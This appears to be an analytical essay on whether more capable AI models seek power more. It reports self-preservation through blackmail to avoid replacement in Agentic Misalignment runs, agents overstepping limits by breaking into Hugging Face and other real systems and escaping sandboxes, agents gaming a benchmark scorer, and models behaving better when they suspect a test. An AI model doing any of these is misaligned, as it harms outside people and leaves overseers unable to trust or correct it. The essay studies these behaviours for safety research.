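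Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), the best-known workplace test, put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried blackmail in 96% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more capable model than Flash, did so in 95%. Capability made no visible difference between the two Gemini models, but Flash's rate was already so high that Pro's could hardly have exceeded it.

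This scenario is the most likely case of imitation, because the planned replacement and the affair appear close together in the model's inbox, a setup that almost anyone who has seen a thriller would expect to lead to blackmail. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Models also blackmailed less when instructed not to, though some still did. The result shows that models can carry out a threat that fits their situation, but we can't treat 96% as an estimate of how often an office assistant would do it.

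### What the agents in real incidents were after

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that should have been isolated from the outside world. No one had invented a scenario to tempt them into doing this. Investigators could also read what the agents wrote as they worked, which is better evidence about motives than a single answer to a question.

The largest case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from another research group to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents had made contact with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that a fault in the benchmark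 made impossible, but they still tried to get a passing mark. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

The agents were seeking power in the behavioural sense, since they gained access that nobody had given them. But they wanted that access in order to get a high score. They hadn't misread their instructions, because agents joined in the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. LeCun's comment that they did exactly what people had asked is therefore wrong about their instructions, though it is right that they had no grand ambitions. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so a selfish wish for a high score doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

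The incident didn't compare models of different capability. OpenAI called one of the models involved its "highly-persistent internal model", and training can increase persistence separately from intelligence. An agent that gives up on an impossible task after an hour has no use for extra access, however intelligent it is.

In September 2026 Anthropic published its own assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had given them one. The company found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise, of coordination between agents or of attempts to evade oversight. It did find recklessness, with models continuing the exercise even when this could cause harm. It also found biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

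The models responded differently to evidence that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers re-ran the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised an attack, the model attacked much less often. That fits well with a misreading of its original instructions, which hadn't said which systems were off limits. Claude Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation. Stronger hints that the target was real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

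An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real. When Anthropic re-ran the episode, however, the model usually continued the attack, so its good behaviour may have been luck. A single transcript is weak evidence of what a model tends to do, whether it behaves well or badly, so this one does little to show that equally capable models can have very different priorities.

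Mythos 5 caused another incident while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43, or 21%, in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the episode as a simulation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

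A model's explanation of its behaviour may therefore be an excuse for something it was going to do anyway, which makes it harder to rule out a desire for power by reading the model's reasoning. Still, a model that wanted power for its own sake would have some reason to keep its access after finishing the exercise, or to look for more than the exercise needed. But Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes tried to stop the task.

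Findings from ordinary use are similar. When Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos 5.1, it found the unwanted behaviour it was reporting in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Even at that low rate, a billion completions could include tens of thousands of cases.

### Whether the errors add up to a goal

Another way to look for a hidden goal is to check whether a model's mistakes point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into bias, which stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, which changes. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

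Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always outputs 14. Its average squared error is 4² = 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0%. Another model outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average squared error is also 16, but its outputs average 10, so all the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 100%. An agent quietly working to gain control should fail more like the first model, with errors that keep favouring the same result.

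Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, across every task and frontier model they measured. The effect of model size depended on the experiment. They conclude that increasing model size alone is unlikely to remove the incoherence.

This is evidence against the idea that a scheming model pursues its goal more consistently the longer it reasons. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. If bias falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, incoherence rises from 20% to 75%, even though both kinds of error have shrunk. A consistent error also doesn't have to involve power. It could be an arithmetic mistake, such as always failing to carry the one.

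Failures on long tasks can also be well organised. The agents at Hugging Face worked together for days on the same unauthorised project. When hundreds of agents check one another's ideas, each may behave less randomly, as people do in organisations. If so, measurements of single models could understate how coherently groups of agents act.

### A newer model that overstepped less

Anthropic's recent models overstep their limits less often than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if capability drove power-seeking. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the improvement in November, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security) gave the figures. The tests used a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the table shows how often models used credentials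 or files from outside it. The table also includes the September test, in which Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and counted severely harmful actions.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Recreated incident | About 80% | About 30% (Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) |
| Weakened sandbox | 39% | 3.3% (Opus 5.5), 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) |

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. The gain in capability therefore came with much less overstepping, so more capable models do not always overstep more.

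Greater capability might still push a model towards taking extra access while better training pushes it away, and training may have had the larger effect between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says it has been removing practice tasks that reward bad behaviour and adding training aimed at good behaviour. When it added more of this training by itself, the model's reasoning was less biased on a test that Anthropic had kept separate. This shows that training can change one of the faults behind the incidents.

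Developers also choose which models to release. After the incidents, Anthropic added tests for this kind of behaviour to its pre-release checks. Such checks can change the correlation among released models, as in the earlier example of 100 agents. Mythos 5 also looks like an unusually bad case, so almost any successor will look good compared with it.

The sandbox figures don't measure a desire for power either. A model might take a file from outside the sandbox because the file helps with its work, or because it failed to recognise that the file was off limits. A fall from 39% to 3.1% could mean that the newer model is more inclined to respect limits, is better at recognising them, finds other ways to finish its task, or detects that it is being watched.

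### Knowing it is a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean the model believed it was, but a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer in tests than it is.

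An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Two models both overstep 40% of the time when they think a situation is real, and never when they suspect a test. If the older model suspects a test in 2.5% of cases, researchers will see it overstep in 0.975 × 40% = 39% of cases. If the newer one suspects a test in 92% of cases, they will see it overstep in 0.08 × 40% = 3.2%. That is almost exactly the fall Anthropic measured, yet the two models would behave identically in real situations.

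There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. In the 2025 blackmail scenario, Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. These two groups of runs may differ in other ways, so the suspicion may not explain the whole gap.

Suspecting that a scenario is a test can also make a model more likely to act harmfully. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model may attack in a hacking exercise because it thinks nothing is real, but behave better in an office scenario because it suspects a test of its ethics. Because the effect can go in either direction, researchers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every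 result.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that Anthropic measures how often awareness occurs but says little about what it changes. Anthropic's automated audits place models in many invented situations, and an investigator with tools for examining the model's internals then looks for signs that it is treating the situation as a test. Such signs were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The rise is modest. Opus 5.5 overstepped in the sandbox about as rarely as Mythos 5.2 but showed less awareness in the audits, which suggests that awareness doesn't fully explain the improvement.

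According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about how much of newer models' better behaviour comes from improved training and how much from knowing that they are being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model says it believed it was in a simulation. That is a sensible safety rule, but to measure the effect of capability, we still need to know what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected it was in a simulation.

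### A comparison that would isolate capability

A developer could isolate the effect of capability by training models of different sizes on the same text, giving them the same further training, and testing them with the same tools and instructions. Comparing models from different companies is much less reliable. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which describes a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, warns that matching models by training compute can mislead, because model families use different ratios of size to data. The organisers gave prizes to 11 of 99 entries after checking the results on several model series they had held back. Claims about power-seeking should pass a similar check.

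Counting each model as a separate piece of evidence can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 23 models in *Utility Engineering* became more alike as they became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because they learned from overlapping text. It would be better to train several models at each size, with different random starting points, and see how much they vary.

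Researchers could use fewer resources by varying how long a single model thinks, which changes its skill but not its training. However, longer thinking also gives the model more chance to detect that it is being tested, and Hägele and colleagues found that it makes failures less coherent. Researchers would need to record both effects.

Weak models may be inclined to seek power but unable to get it. If researchers count only successful attempts, they will find more power-seeking in strong models even if all the models are equally inclined to seek power. One solution is to make extra access equally easy for every model to get, for example by putting it behind a clearly labelled button, and to check beforehand that each model understands what the button does. Testing Carlsmith's argument requires a different experiment, because he expects capability to matter partly by making power easier to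 get. Researchers would have to vary the difficulty and see whether strong models start taking power at the point where they can expect to succeed.

The tests should also include power that is of no use. Suppose a small and a large model from the same series each get the button in two kinds of task. This table shows, with invented numbers, how often each model presses it.

| | Small model | Large model |
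|---|---|---|
| Access helps with the task | 10% | 30% |
| Access is useless | 8% | 9% |

The large model presses the button far more often than the small one when access helps, and hardly more often when it doesn't. This would support Bostrom's argument, since the larger model is better at recognizing when power is useful. If its rate with useless access were 28% instead of 9%, we would need another explanation, such as a habit from training or a desire for power itself. Repeating the tasks with a clear rule against pressing the button and without the dramatic details would help distinguish misread instructions and imitation from the other explanations.

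A model's awareness of being tested is the hardest thing to hold constant. If a model suspects a test in 96 cases out of 100, researchers can observe how it behaves without that suspicion in only four. They could instead place harmless opportunities to gain power in a model's ordinary work, such as a permission that a real programming job doesn't require, and record whether the model takes them. They could also add and remove hints that a situation is a test and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. A model that behaves the same either way is easier to compare with others, even if it suspects a test every time.

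Measuring rare behaviour takes many runs. Researchers would need about 750 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that oversteps in 3% of cases from one that oversteps in 6%, at the usual level of statistical significance. That is practical for a short task, but much less so for exercises like Anthropic's, in which a single run took between 10 and 34 hours. Carlsmith would also expect power to be most useful in long tasks.
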